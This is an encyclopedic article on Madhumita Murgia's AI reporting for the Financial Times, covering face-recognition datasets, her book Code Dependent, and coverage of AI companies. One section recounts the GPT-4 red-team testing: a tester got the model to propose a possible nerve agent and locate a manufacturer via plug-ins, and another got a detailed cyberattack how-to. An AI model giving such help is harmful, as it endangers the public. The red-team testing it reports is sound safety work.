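# Madhumita Murgia's reporting on artificial intelligence for the Financial Times

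## Her route to the AI beat and the 2019 investigation of face databases

Madhumita Murgia is the first artificial intelligence editor of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. She has written about AI for more than a decade, and her work records how the technology reached people who had no part in building it. She also wrote *Code Dependent* (2024), a book about people whose lives AI systems have changed. Her 2019 investigation of face databases led Microsoft to withdraw a public collection of some ten million face images, and a team at Princeton University later counted how often researchers went on using it.

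Murgia grew up in Mumbai. According to her literary agency, PEW Literary, she studied biology at Oxford, joined a team there working on an AIDS vaccine, and then took a master's in science journalism at New York University. She became associate editor of the technology magazine Wired UK and technology editor of the Telegraph, and joined the FT in 2016 (Tobitt, 2023, *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech*, in the trade paper Press Gazette). She was the FT's European technology correspondent for several years. The British Journalism Awards shortlisted her for technology journalism in 2020 and 2021, and in 2024 the UK Press Awards named her science and technology journalist of the year for stories on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) and its effect on business.

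In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*, Murgia said that being a graduate student in immunology had led her to expect new science to provide solutions, and that Wired at the time looked at innovations through "very rose colored spectacles". She now calls herself a realist about AI.

The FT announced her appointment as AI editor in February 2023. According to InPublishing's *Financial Times appoints Madhumita Murgia*, the FT said she would be its lead correspondent on the business, companies, policy and science of AI. She would also help the technology news editor, Murad Ahmed, develop the coverage and lend her expertise to other reporters, especially those in San Francisco. In a Nieman Lab interview excerpted in *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor* (Roush, 2023), Murgia said the job was to break news and to "dive deep into how AI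 technologies work", then to follow the effects through industries and daily life. Colleagues on the media and education beats had already come to her with ideas.

Murgia told Hendrix how her post came about. She, Richard Waters on the American West Coast and John Thornhill had all written about AI for years. Shortly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Roula Khalaf, the FT's editor, decided that the paper should use that experience. Murgia said they hoped to be "the rational voices" and to work out with correspondents in China, India, Europe and the Middle East which AI stories in their regions deserved coverage. Much of this work doesn't carry a byline, so a list of her articles understates her part in the FT's coverage since 2023. Her earlier articles give a fuller picture of her work in those years, and the most consequential of them are about face databases.

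### Faces as training data

Facial recognition software identifies a person by comparing their face with stored images. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the process in *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021). A camera captures a face, and the software measures its features, turns them into a "biometric template" and estimates how similar that template is to another.

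The software learns which measurements matter from training data (the images, text or records in which an AI system finds patterns). To learn faces, it needs many pictures of each of many people. Two photographs of the same woman, taken ten years apart and in different light, may look less alike than photographs of two strangers taken in the same studio, so the system needs examples of both cases to learn to distinguish them.

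*Who's using your face?* (Murgia, 2019) recounts how the US defence department paid military personnel in the 1990s to pose for one of the first large face databases. By 2007 researchers had begun to see that systems built on such studio portraits would fail outside the studio, where people turn away, stand in shadow or wear scarves. That year the University of Massachusetts, Amherst released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of named faces from online news stories, which became the field's most widely used benchmark. Researchers also learned from it that they could collect varied faces from the internet in bulk, for free and without having to ask the people pictured.

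### The April 2019 feature

Murgia's feature appeared in FT Magazine on 19 April 2019. It begins with Jillian York, an activist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. A friend had told York that her face was in a US government database. She found nearly a dozen images of herself there, dating from 2008 to 2015. Some were stills from YouTube videos of her talks, and two were photographs that another friend had taken at closed meetings.

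A contractor for Iarpa, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, built the database, IJB-C. It held 21,294 face images of 3,500 people and deliberately included people who were not celebrities. The FT confirmed that the others in it included three EFF board members, an Al Jazeera journalist and at least three political activists from the Middle East, none of whom had known they were in it.

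The friend who tipped York off was Adam Harvey, an American artist and researcher in Berlin who had earlier designed make-up and hairstyles that hide a face from recognition software. Since 2010 he had collected more than 300 face datasets, and he had identified about 5,000 academic papers that cited them. Researchers who use a dataset normally cite it, and their papers list their employers, so the citations show roughly where the faces went. Harvey put his findings online that same week as a searchable database, MegaPixels. The FT worked with him on the investigation, and Murgia interviewed people who were in the datasets, questioned the academics who had built them and obtained a response from Facebook.

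They found that collection practices varied considerably, so their findings do not amount to a single scandal. Much of the material came from photo and video sites such as Flickr and YouTube, under Creative Commons licences, which are standard permissions that let others reuse a picture. The picture's owner grants the licence, which covers copyright, but the person pictured is often someone else who has not agreed to anything. Ryan Merkley, then chief executive of Creative Commons, had made this point a month earlier, writing that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

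Murgia describes the licences as allowing anyone to reuse images for academic and commercial purposes, which is too simple. Harvey later checked the licences of all 3,311,471 Flickr photos behind another face collection, MegaFace, and reports in *MegaFace* (2021) that 69% prohibited commercial use. All the photos required a credit to the photographer, and the dataset gave none. For that collection at least, the licences were a weak defence even on copyright grounds.

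Other sets came from cameras. At the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, the computer scientist Terry Boult used a long-range surveillance camera to photograph about 1,700 students without their knowledge on 20 days in 2012 and 2013. Boult told Murgia that state law did not require permission to film in a public place as long as he did not know who the students were. At Duke University in North Carolina, researchers filmed students with eight cameras and put up posters saying so. Ergys Ristani, one of the researchers, told her that a review board had approved the work and that no student had asked to be left out. A third set, Brainwash, came from a livestreaming camera in a San Francisco café of the same name.

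The feature also gives the researchers' case that face analysis might one day detect dementia or a drunk driver. Some of them argued that if universities could not share face data, only companies like Facebook and Google, with billions of their users' pictures, could build good systems. Karl Ricanek, a professor who had built two public face datasets, said he worried more about those companies than about governments. This is a serious argument for shared datasets, but it has little bearing on whether the people in them should have had a say, since a public dataset can also consist of volunteers, though it would cost more and the pictures would be less natural.

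Once the databases were shared, their makers did not control who used them. Papers citing the Iarpa series came from 21 countries. Its users included NEC, a Japanese supplier of software to police forces, and SenseTime, a Chinese company that sold facial recognition to the Chinese police. China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the country's top military body, used both an earlier Iarpa set and a Facebook collection of more than 37,000 Flickr photos, some of children. Facebook replied that it had never collaborated with the Chinese government on facial recognition.

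A citation is good evidence that a research group worked with a set of faces, but weaker evidence that those faces helped to build a product on sale. Murgia mostly observes this distinction, writing that the faces "may have contributed" to commercial and surveillance systems. She is less careful about York. The article describes York realising that her face had helped to build systems in federal use, but it does not trace any particular system back to the database.

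### MS Celeb and its deletion

The April feature mentions Microsoft's collection only briefly, as "a database of one million faces" in which the technology writer Adam Greenfield had found himself. The figure is wrong, or at least misleading. The million in the set's full name, MS-Celeb-1M, referred to the number of celebrities that Microsoft had challenged researchers to recognise. The FT's follow-up report in June, republished by the Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, gives the better figures of more than 10 million images and nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft had published the set in 2016 and called it the largest of its kind open to the public.

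The images came from search engines and videos, again under Creative Commons terms, and nobody had asked the people in them. Some of those people were not celebrities, despite the "Celeb" in the set's name. Harvey found the journalists Kim Zetter and Adrian Chen in the set, along with Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of the data economy, and Julie Brill, a former US consumer protection official. Greenfield told the FT that he was "in no sense a public person". Judging by citations in research papers, the commercial users included IBM, Panasonic, Alibaba, Nvidia, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii. The last two supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where China was tracking and interning Uighurs and other Muslims. Microsoft had also trained its algorithms on the set.

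Microsoft had removed the collection from its website by the time of the June report. The company said in one statement that the site "was intended for academic purposes" and that the employee who ran it had since left. It also said that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". These explanations are just about compatible, but Microsoft did not mention consent, the Chinese users or the press in either. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, suspected a legal motive, because European data protection law restricts the processing of biometric data and Microsoft's lawyers might have seen no legal basis for distributing images of faces. Microsoft said it was not aware of any such implications.

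Harvey states on the *MegaFace* page that Microsoft withdrew the set because of his joint investigation with the FT. Microsoft never said so, and the claim rests on timing. The FT says that Microsoft acted within days of its reporting on the set, but sources disagree about the date of the removal. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) puts it in June 2019, while *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, a 2021 Princeton paper by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, puts it in April. April fits better with the FT's account, and June would then be when the public learned of the removal. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan also treat the removal as a response to ethical criticism, and note that the end of a research challenge is not a common reason to take down its data.

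Other collections went offline in the same months. Stanford University said it had removed Brainwash at the request of a researcher whose study had used it. The Colorado set was taken down temporarily because the FT article had exposed some of its metadata, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. Duke did not answer the FT, but in June 2019 one of the dataset's creators apologised for breaking the review board's guidelines. The team had recorded outdoors and released the data without protections, according to *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan. The board had approved a study, but the team had departed from its terms, which is hard to reconcile with what Ristani had told Murgia in April.

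### What the deletion achieved

Harvey doubted from the start that it would achieve much. "You can't make a data set disappear," he told the FT in June 2019. People who had downloaded the files were already reposting them. The Princeton paper is the best test of his prediction.

Peng and colleagues listed 54 face and person datasets and chose three for close study. MS Celeb and Duke MTMC were the most cited of those that their creators had withdrawn. Labeled Faces in the Wild came a close second on the whole list by total citations and was well ahead of the leader in citations per year. For each dataset, they looked for "derivatives", meaning new datasets that reuse the original images, datasets that add labels to those images, and recognition models, already trained on the data, that anyone can download and run. They then gathered the papers that cited a dataset or its derivatives, and the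 first author read a sample of 946 to see which had actually used the data.

| | MS Celeb | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the set or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original set still online | Yes, on two archive sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still online | 5 | 2 |
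| Repositories with pre-trained models still online | 20 | 0 |

The sample covered a fifth of the citing papers, so the total for 2020 was probably around 270 uses of MS Celeb and 365 of the Duke data. These are low estimates, because the researchers kept finding derivatives missing from their list. In the earlier post, Peng and colleagues counted at least 135 papers that used the Duke data after its removal, 116 of them through derived sets, and called the removal "only a cosmetic response".

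"Cosmetic" may be a little strong for the takedowns. Some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before Microsoft and Duke removed the files, and nobody knows how many more there would have been if the files had stayed up. The Duke original did become hard to find. But the study covers only published research, so its figures leave out any use inside companies.

Taking down the website made the licensing problem worse, because Microsoft's licence disappeared with it. That licence had allowed only non-commercial research and had forbidden redistribution. Of the 21 repositories of pre-trained models that Peng and colleagues found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. A company that would have avoided the photographs could therefore download a model trained on them. Microsoft never told people to stop using the data, so a researcher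 in 2020 had no official notice to go by.

Respectable institutions also kept copies in circulation. A group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned version of MS Celeb as training data for a competition at a major computer vision conference in 2019. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, a study prompted by concern over how such data is collected, used the same version in its experiments, on the grounds that realistic results required a realistic dataset.

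*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS Celeb in December 2022, down from 21 in an earlier count. Its search was a Google query for the dataset's name plus "GitHub", so the drop may be due more to the search method than to a real decline in use.

The investigation therefore quickly changed what institutions were willing to host, but it had much less effect on the data itself. The people in MS Celeb whom the FT contacted had not known they were in it, and by the time they found out, Microsoft could no longer remove their pictures from the copies in circulation.

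### King's Cross and the NHS records

Two later FT stories are also about personal data being used in ways people had not heard about. The coverage that followed credits the newspaper rather than Murgia, so her work on them is unconfirmed. They are included here because they fall within her beat and date from her time as the FT's European technology correspondent.

In August 2019 the FT reported that the developer of King's Cross, a 67-acre estate in central London, was using facial recognition in its security cameras. BBC News' *Data regulator probes King's Cross facial recognition tech* reported that the ICO had opened an investigation and that the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, had written to the developer about "serious and widespread concern". The developer first told the mayor that it was rolling out an upgraded system to spot "flagged" individuals, such as missing persons and past offenders,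 according to City AM's *King’s Cross ditches facial recognition technology after watchdog savaged plans*. In early September it changed course, saying that two cameras had used the technology between May 2016 and March 2018, that it had deleted the data, and that it had "no plans" to bring the system back, according to Research Live's *Facial recognition tech ‘not currently used’ at King’s Cross*.

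The police were also involved. Both forces concerned at first told the BBC that they knew of no involvement. A Metropolitan Police report to the mayor then disclosed that officers in Camden had been giving the estate pictures of wanted people, known offenders and missing persons under a 2016 agreement, according to Privacy International's *King’s Cross has been watching you*. The ICO sent King's Cross a letter with the outcome of its investigation in 2019. When somebody requested a copy, the regulator withheld part of the information, according to the ICO's notice *IC-389598-Z4N3* (2025). By June 2021 the ICO had completed six investigations of live facial recognition in public places, very likely including the one at King's Cross, and had closed them all without further action because the organisations had stopped using it.

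In the other story, published in May 2021, the FT revealed that NHS Digital, which ran the health service's IT systems in England, would pool the medical records of around 55 million patients from their family doctors and let academic and commercial third parties use them for research and planning. The records included details of mental and sexual health, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NHS to Share Patient Data with Third Parties*. Collection was due to start on 1 July, but a delay until 1 September was announced on 8 June, according to Sidley's *NHS’ Plans to Share Patient Records with Third Parties*. Unlike with MS Celeb, the objections came before anyone had copied the database. The law firm adds that NHS Digital had been collecting data from family doctors for more than ten years, and that patients had been able to opt out since 2013.

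## Code Dependent: the people, the argument and the reviews

The people in the face databases did not know that researchers were using their pictures. In *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* (2024), Murgia looked for others in a similar position, whose pay, health care or dealings with the police depended on AI systems they had no part in designing. In *Guilt by Algorithm*, Carl Miller quotes her as looking for "real-world encounters with AI" in which the effects of relying on such systems were clear.

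Murgia argues that AI does most damage to people who are already disadvantaged, including refugees, insecure workers, ethnic minorities and women, and that the damage goes unnoticed because few outsiders understand the systems. The technology's makers appear in the book much less often than the people it affects. The reporting covers Kenya, Bulgaria, Argentina, India, the Netherlands and the United States, and each chapter begins with a person's story. Murgia said in Esquire Singapore's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024) that she handed in the manuscript two months after ChatGPT came out. Most of the systems in the book are therefore an older kind of AI, which scores people or looks for patterns in pictures.

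### Data labellers in Nairobi

Data labelling is the paid work of marking up images or text so that an AI system can learn from them. A labeller may spend a shift drawing boxes around the pedestrians, cars and street signs in driving footage. Self-driving car software learns to recognise pedestrians from millions of such examples.

Murgia had written about the data-labelling industry for the FT in 2019. Eponymous Pickle's *Data Labeling* (2019) summarises her feature as describing hundreds of thousands of workers in lower-income countries. The feature quoted Leila Janah, the founder of Samasource (now Sama), an American company that employs labellers in East Africa. She said her workers came mostly from informal settlements and villages and valued "a job that pays well, and gives you computer skills".

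For the book, Murgia spent time in the homes of Sama's workers in Nairobi, and part of what she found supports Janah. Nearly everyone she met had previously done manual work, such as selling chicken patties on the street, domestic service or construction. The new wage let some families put their children through school or move to a better home, though often still in Kibera, a poor settlement in the city. Murgia told Vieira, who interviewed her for the London School of Economics (LSE), that the jobs were "genuinely lifting a lot of workers out of poverty".

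She also found that these gains were limited. The workers had hourly targets and fixed breaks, and often did not know which company they were working for. Many had signed agreements that forbade them to tell their families, or even a lawyer, who the client was. In Sofia, where refugees from the Middle East labelled data from home for about $4 an hour, conditions were easier, but complaining was still risky. When Heba, an Iraqi mother of three who worked in the evenings, wrote directly to the client to object to a new shift system, the platform suspended her for a month.

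Murgia put the Nairobi wage at roughly $3 an hour. In one interview she called it the "minimum living wage" and in another the local minimum wage. A minimum wage is the least an employer may legally pay, while a living wage is what a household needs to get by. *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) is less favourable to Sama. Based on fieldwork at three of the company's centres in Kenya and Uganda, it reports low wages and insecure work. The two accounts are compatible, since a job can be better than street selling and still pay badly.

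The harshest case in the chapter is Daniel, a South African who had expected to work with marketing content. At Sama he spent hours looking at beheadings and child abuse for $2.20 an hour, according to BookPage. He was removing illegal posts from Facebook, which also trained its software to recognise them. He sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner.

Murgia concludes that the labellers get too small a share of the wealth they help create. She compared their pay with the price of a Tesla and asked what a fair wage would be, but she doesn't propose one. Her comparison would apply to many supply chains, and she likened the labellers to factory workers who make Gucci shoes.

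Kenya's labellers have since formed the Data Labelers Association. It has about 800 members, and Kenya has no law on data annotation, according to the news agency AFP. Kalia (2026) reports in *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* that one of the founders began her career at Sama, and that they now want to organise with workers in India and the Philippines. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford project that rates employers, assessed Sama and listed changes the company had made. However, Owuor (2026) reports in *Mutemi* that Daniel's lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, spoke on Kenyan radio in April 2026 about recent layoffs at Sama and blamed them on long-standing faults in the industry. The layoffs threaten the regular wage that Murgia had found to be the main benefit of working there.

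### Amsterdam's lists

Most of the book's other cases involve automated decision systems, software that scores or ranks people and so influences how an authority or employer treats them. One case is Amsterdam, which in 2011 began a list called the Top600 for people with records of robbery, burglary and serious violence. In 2016 the city added the Top400, for people aged 12 to 24 who had done nothing so serious but whose behaviour worried officials. Each person on the Top400 got a "director", who coordinated police, schools and social services around them for at least two years.

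PILP's *Top400* (2022), a report for a Dutch public-interest litigation group, draws on more than 4,000 pages of city and police documents to show how the selection worked. Under the 2021 rules, one way onto the list was an arrest on suspicion of a serious crime in the previous five years, plus three of seven signs of trouble at home or school. A boy could qualify after a single arrest, without a conviction, if he had often missed school, changed primary school three times and seen violence at home.

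Young people could also be added because of ProKid+, a police risk tool that estimated whether a child aged 12 to 18 would ever commit a robbery. It used police records about the child, the home address and other suspects linked to the child. In July 2016 the city added 125 young people on this basis, including some who had committed no serious offence.

Murgia told Publishers Weekly that the city just sent families a letter, and that the recipient, often a single mother, felt that the government was bursting into her home to tell her that her son would probably become a criminal. She told Vieira that many other parents weren't informed and did not understand why their child was on a list. An internal briefing supports her account. It told staff who were to speak to the parents of the ProKid+ children "DO NOT NAME" the system, the child's likelihood of offending or the predictive value. A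 mother who did not know that a risk tool had picked out her son could not dispute the result.

The city meant the list to help the boys, but they experienced it as punishment. Murgia writes that the lists "were more than predictors. They were curses". Police kept stopping one boy to ask for his identity card, and such contact could extend a boy's time on the list. According to Miller, gangs also tried to recruit boys from the Top400.

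Some details in her interviews are wrong. She told Vieira that the second list, the Top400, consisted largely of siblings of boys on the first, but it had its own criteria, although care services screened the younger siblings of everyone on it. ProKid+ was also no longer among the criteria by 2021. The remaining method only counts arrests, school records and similar entries and checks who meets every condition, according to *Person-centred approach*, a page on the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. For much of its existence, the Top400 was therefore a bureaucratic checklist that used very little AI. Officials also changed the criteria under political pressure. The list never reached 400 names, and councillors asked whether the city could stretch the rules to fill the places it had paid for.

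It is also unclear whether the lists caused crime. ThePrint's *‘Neither artificial, nor intelligent’*, a report on a talk by Murgia in Delhi, says she found that ProKid led children to commit more crime. The best evidence is a 2023 study of the older Top600 list by the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. People on that list reoffended slightly more than a comparable group outside it, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). The researchers thought the listed people's severe problems might explain the result.

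That study led Amsterdam and its partners to announce in February 2025 that a single new method would replace both lists from 2026 (the Top400 had by then become "Safe Alternative"). Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring council that takes part in the scheme, sets out the plan. Police, prisons and care providers would nominate people, and the partners would judge each case, with advice from a panel that includes parents and people formerly on the lists. The partners also dropped the aim of keeping younger siblings out of crime, because it had stigmatised families. Murgia had asked for much of this, though nominations give officials more discretion than fixed rules did.

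### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

Salta is a poor province in northern Argentina with a high rate of teenage pregnancy. In March 2018 its Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft presented a system that would predict which girls were likely to become pregnant, so that the government could step in early. A month later the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the system could identify, five or six years in advance, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy. The ministry's technology coordinator said the model's precision was close to 90%, according to the Transnational Institute (2023).

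These figures meant very little. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reports that an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires examined the system that July and found that the developers had tested the model on the same records it had learned from. A high score therefore didn't show how well the model would do with girls whose records were new to it. The laboratory also found that the data were biased and could not show whether a girl would become pregnant in future.

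The ministry had collected data only on girls and young women aged 10 to 19. It recorded their ethnicity, any disability and whether their bathroom had hot water, but nothing on contraception, sex education or sexual violence.

Murgia walked through the neighbourhoods with Norma Gutiarraz, who appears in the chapter. In some areas the system had flagged nearly three quarters of families. Flagging so many gave officials little help in deciding where to go first, and any visitor could see that these families needed sanitation, health care, jobs and schools. The scheme closed before almost any women had benefited because officials had not explained it to the people in it, according to Miller. By then Salta had shared the system with other Argentine provinces and with Colombia, so it may have stayed in use elsewhere.

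Murgia treats Salta as an example of techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any social problem. Hagerty and colleagues put more weight on politics. The system became public in the week that Argentina's Congress began hearings on legalising abortion. Urtubey opposed legalisation, as did the founder of a charity that helped to run the scheme. Hagerty and colleagues trace the system to an older Argentine tradition of state surveillance of mothers, rooted in eugenics. If they are right, the officials were not simply naive about software, and better data would have left much of the problem in place.

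### Tuberculosis and knee pain

Murgia is most hopeful about medicine. At Chinchpada Christian Hospital in western India, Ashita Singh treats patients from a mostly indigenous population of about a million. People there die of tuberculosis, a treatable disease, because nobody has diagnosed them. Singh uses qTrack, an app that checks chest X-rays for signs of the disease, as a second opinion. Her feedback helped the developers improve the software, and after its wider release diagnosis and treatment of tuberculosis in the region rose by 35%, according to BookPage. This before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the software and how much from screening more people.

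The app works as an aid because Singh can overrule it and her patients still see a doctor. Murgia worries that poorer places will lose this arrangement. She told Hendrix that health care might split into two classes, with human doctors for those who can pay and flawed AI tools for everyone else.

Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency doctor and AI researcher at Berkeley, used the technology to check doctors' judgement. Black patients in the United States often report more pain than doctors would expect from their scans, and people have tended to attribute the gap to causes outside the body, such as racism in the health system. A system trained on doctors' assessments of X-rays will repeat their oversights, so Obermeyer trained his on knee scans paired with the patients' own pain ratings. It predicted Black patients' pain much better than doctors did, which means the scans must have contained signs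 of pain that the doctors were missing.

Murgia told Hendrix that researchers can now look for what is "biologically different" about the knees of Black patients. That claim goes further than the result supports, because a visible difference in a knee could come from years of physical work or late treatment, and the system's success at predicting pain does not identify the cause.

### The common argument

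Murgia makes one argument across these cases, which she set out most fully to Hendrix. AI systems are "predictive statistical engines" and will always make some mistakes. People trust a computer's answer more than they should, so nobody catches the mistakes, and software repeats them on a scale that no single official could. The people harmed usually have the least power to object, partly because the poor have more contact with the state and so leave more data.

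The argument fits Salta best. It fits Amsterdam less well because, according to the Algorithm Register, an analyst, the person compiling the file or the director could reverse a selection at every step. Even so, families could not appeal if nobody told them what had happened. The labellers' complaint is a separate one about pay and power, and would remain even if the software made no errors.

Two other chapters are about people who have nowhere to complain. In one, women find their faces in deepfake pornography, which remained legal in most countries. In the other, Uber Eats couriers cannot see how the app calculates their pay. One of them, Armin Samii, discovered by accident that he was being underpaid and wrote a program, UberCheats, so that others could check their own trips. Murgia also told his story in an FT feature, which Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data* lists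 as *The Delivery Rider Who Took on His Faceless Boss*.

The book ends at the Vatican, where Murgia attended a meeting of Catholic, Jewish and Muslim leaders with technology companies and governments. A rabbi told her that religious leaders had made huge mistakes over the centuries, largely because of power. Murgia saw the same danger in a few companies that governments struggle to control. Some reviewers found this an odd ending.

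She also offers ten questions for anyone facing an AI system. She modelled them on a physicist's short list of conditions for a working quantum computer, written long before anyone could build one. The most important questions are who oversees a system's decisions, whether a person can appeal, and whether there is a human alternative. Amsterdam would have failed on the second, however good its predictions were. Others cover what labellers should earn, how to pay people whose writing or music trains AI, and whether a system would meet the rules that already apply to other devices. She told Vieira that people don't need to repair a technology they barely understand, because they can fix "human error, regulatory failure, institutional bias".

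### Reception

*Code Dependent* made the shortlist for the Women's Prize for Non-Fiction in 2024. According to Pan Macmillan, the Times called it "the *No Logo* of the 2020s", after Naomi Klein's book on global brands, and the Guardian found it "highly readable and deeply important". Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and praised its "clarity and compassion", while Publishers Weekly (2024) called it "biting and skeptical". Miller thought its most important revelation was how much governments now depend on big technology companies, such as Microsoft in Salta, because they cannot build AI themselves. A Brazilian translation, *Refém do algoritmo*, came out in 2025.

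Marie Oldfield, reviewing the book for the LSE, was much more critical. She found the case studies compelling but thought the book lacked rigorous analysis. She writes that it has no clear method, does not justify its choice of cases or define "algorithm", and gives a technically wrong account of machine learning. She accuses Murgia of cherry-picking research and of accepting the use of patients' X-rays without mentioning consent, while treating the same use of faces as an invasion of privacy. She also thinks much of the book is really about workers' rights, refugees and the world economy.

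This last objection is partly fair, because Heba's suspension and the Nairobi wages are labour disputes, and Amsterdam's lists mostly came from counting records. But AI companies need labelled data, so the conditions in which people produce it belong in a book about AI. Oldfield also complains that the book calls the labellers slaves, but in the passage that BookPage quotes, the word is Mutemi's. The Nairobi chapter also looks at the good and bad effects of a technology together, which Oldfield says Murgia avoids.

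The complaint about method is stronger. Because Murgia chose her cases for the harm or promise in them, they can't show how common either is. They also can't show whether people would have fared better without the software, since Amsterdam's police might have stopped the same boys anyway. This kind of reporting can establish that something happened, how it came about and what the people affected knew at the time. The book is strong on that last point, and the city's instruction to keep quiet about ProKid+ supports it. Researchers had to compare reoffending rates to find out whether the lists reduced crime, and examine the data to find out whether Salta's predictions were any good. They found little to defend in either scheme.

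## Reporting on AI companies and AI policy since 2023

Most of the systems in *Code Dependent* belonged to governments and employers. As AI editor, Murgia turned to reporting on the few companies that build generative AI. A labeller in Nairobi or a mother in Amsterdam could tell her what had happened to them, but much of what matters about OpenAI or Google DeepMind is known only to insiders, who have reasons to present it favourably.

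### The scientists behind the transformer

Murgia's July 2023 feature *Transformers* traces generative AI back to eight researchers at Google. It opens early in 2017 in a hallway at the company's Mountain View campus, where Ashish Vaswani and Jakob Uszkoreit were discussing how to improve Google Translate. They had been working with a colleague, Illia Polosukhin, on an idea they called self-attention. Five others joined them, and in June 2017 the group published a short paper, "Attention Is All You Need". Llion Jones, one of the eight, says the title was a reference to the Beatles.

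The transformer, the design in that paper, breaks a text into small pieces and calculates how much each piece affects the meaning of every other. It does this for all the pieces at once instead of reading them in order, so it can learn from enormous amounts of text using many chips in parallel. Google built it for translation, but it now powers all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, as *Transformers* explains. Murgia and the FT's Visual Storytelling team also made an illustrated guide to how transformers work and where they go wrong. The research blog beSpacific reproduces their introduction, which describes "more explanatory journalism" as a big goal of the FT's AI coverage.

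The 2017 paper was already famous, and the feature's new material was about its authors. All eight had left Google, and seven spoke to the Financial Times. Murgia presents their departure as an example of the "innovator's dilemma", the business scholar Clayton Christensen's term for how small newcomers overtake industry leaders. In her account, Google had grown into a bureaucracy that launched products slowly and could not keep the scientists it had trained. Google said it was proud of the work and called the loss of talented people "bittersweet".

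The departures are documented, but the explanation comes largely from people who had left, most of them to found companies. They had good reason to think Google was the wrong place for their ideas. Investors were also offering AI researchers large sums, which might have drawn them away even from a nimbler employer.

One of the eight, Noam Shazeer, returned to Google in 2024. Other senior people have since left. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years, along with three colleagues, to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google will invest in the company and sell it computing power.

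### The testers of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it hired 50 academics and other experts as a "red team" to look for harmful things the model could do. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) described what they found. The FT interviewed 14 of them.

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, asked GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He used plug-ins to give the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found somewhere to have the compound made. The article's opening calls the compound "an entirely new nerve agent", but the article doesn't describe anyone making or testing it. White's test showed that the model would help with such a request, but not whether the compound would work.

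The other testers found less dramatic faults. Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, asked the model questions in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only African tester, said the model once "acted like a white person talking to me". Lauren Kahn, who studied cyberattacks on military systems, had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who is queer, tried to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy, which claims to change a person's sexual orientation. It kept refusing, even when he posed as religious.

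Murgia also found that each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model. The whole team therefore put in at most 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Most of those interviewed earned around $100 an hour, compared with about $3 for the labellers Murgia met in Nairobi.

The article's evidence is weaker on what OpenAI did with the findings. Murgia states as fact that White's discovery allowed the company to ensure such answers would not appear in the public version, but she quotes no tester who had checked. Kahn and other security testers did see the answers become considerably safer, and many on the team called the assessment rigorous, but Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions. OpenAI had chosen and paid all of these testers, though they still criticised it.

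Several of the testers thought testing should continue after the launch. Heather Frase of Georgetown University wanted a public ledger of incidents, and her institute, CSET, repeated the proposal in its summary of the interview. OpenAI later set up a standing network of outside experts to consult throughout a model's development, instead of only before major releases. This addresses part of the testers' complaint, but OpenAI still decides whom to consult, and the network does not replace a public ledger.

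### Altman, Microsoft and "superintelligence"

Another tester, Dan Hendrycks, had worried about plug-ins and asked what would happen if a chatbot could get into someone's bank account or send the police to their house. Seven months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described similar abilities as a source of revenue. He told the FT that the company was working on agents that could make payments, send emails and file claims.

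The Financial Times interview *OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'* dates from 13 November 2023, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Expects 'To Raise a Lot More Over Time' From Microsoft*. Reprints and summaries credit only the newspaper, so Murgia's authorship is unconfirmed, though OpenAI was central to her reporting.

The main news was that Altman expected to raise "a lot more over time" from Microsoft and others. Microsoft had invested $10bn in OpenAI that year in a deal that valued the company at $29bn. When the FT asked whether Microsoft would keep investing, Altman said "I'd hope so", which is weaker than the headline. He also said that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. The company was still unprofitable because of training costs. Altman said revenue growth had been "good" but gave no figures.

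Altman described his research using the term "superintelligence", meaning a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Otherwise he spoke mostly of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. The more dramatic term spread more widely, and Fox Business used it in the headline *ChatGPT company OpenAI aiming for 'superintelligence,' as it seeks more Microsoft funding*. By late 2025 Meta and Microsoft both had "superintelligence" teams, and Fortune (2025) called the idea "better marketing than science" for now.

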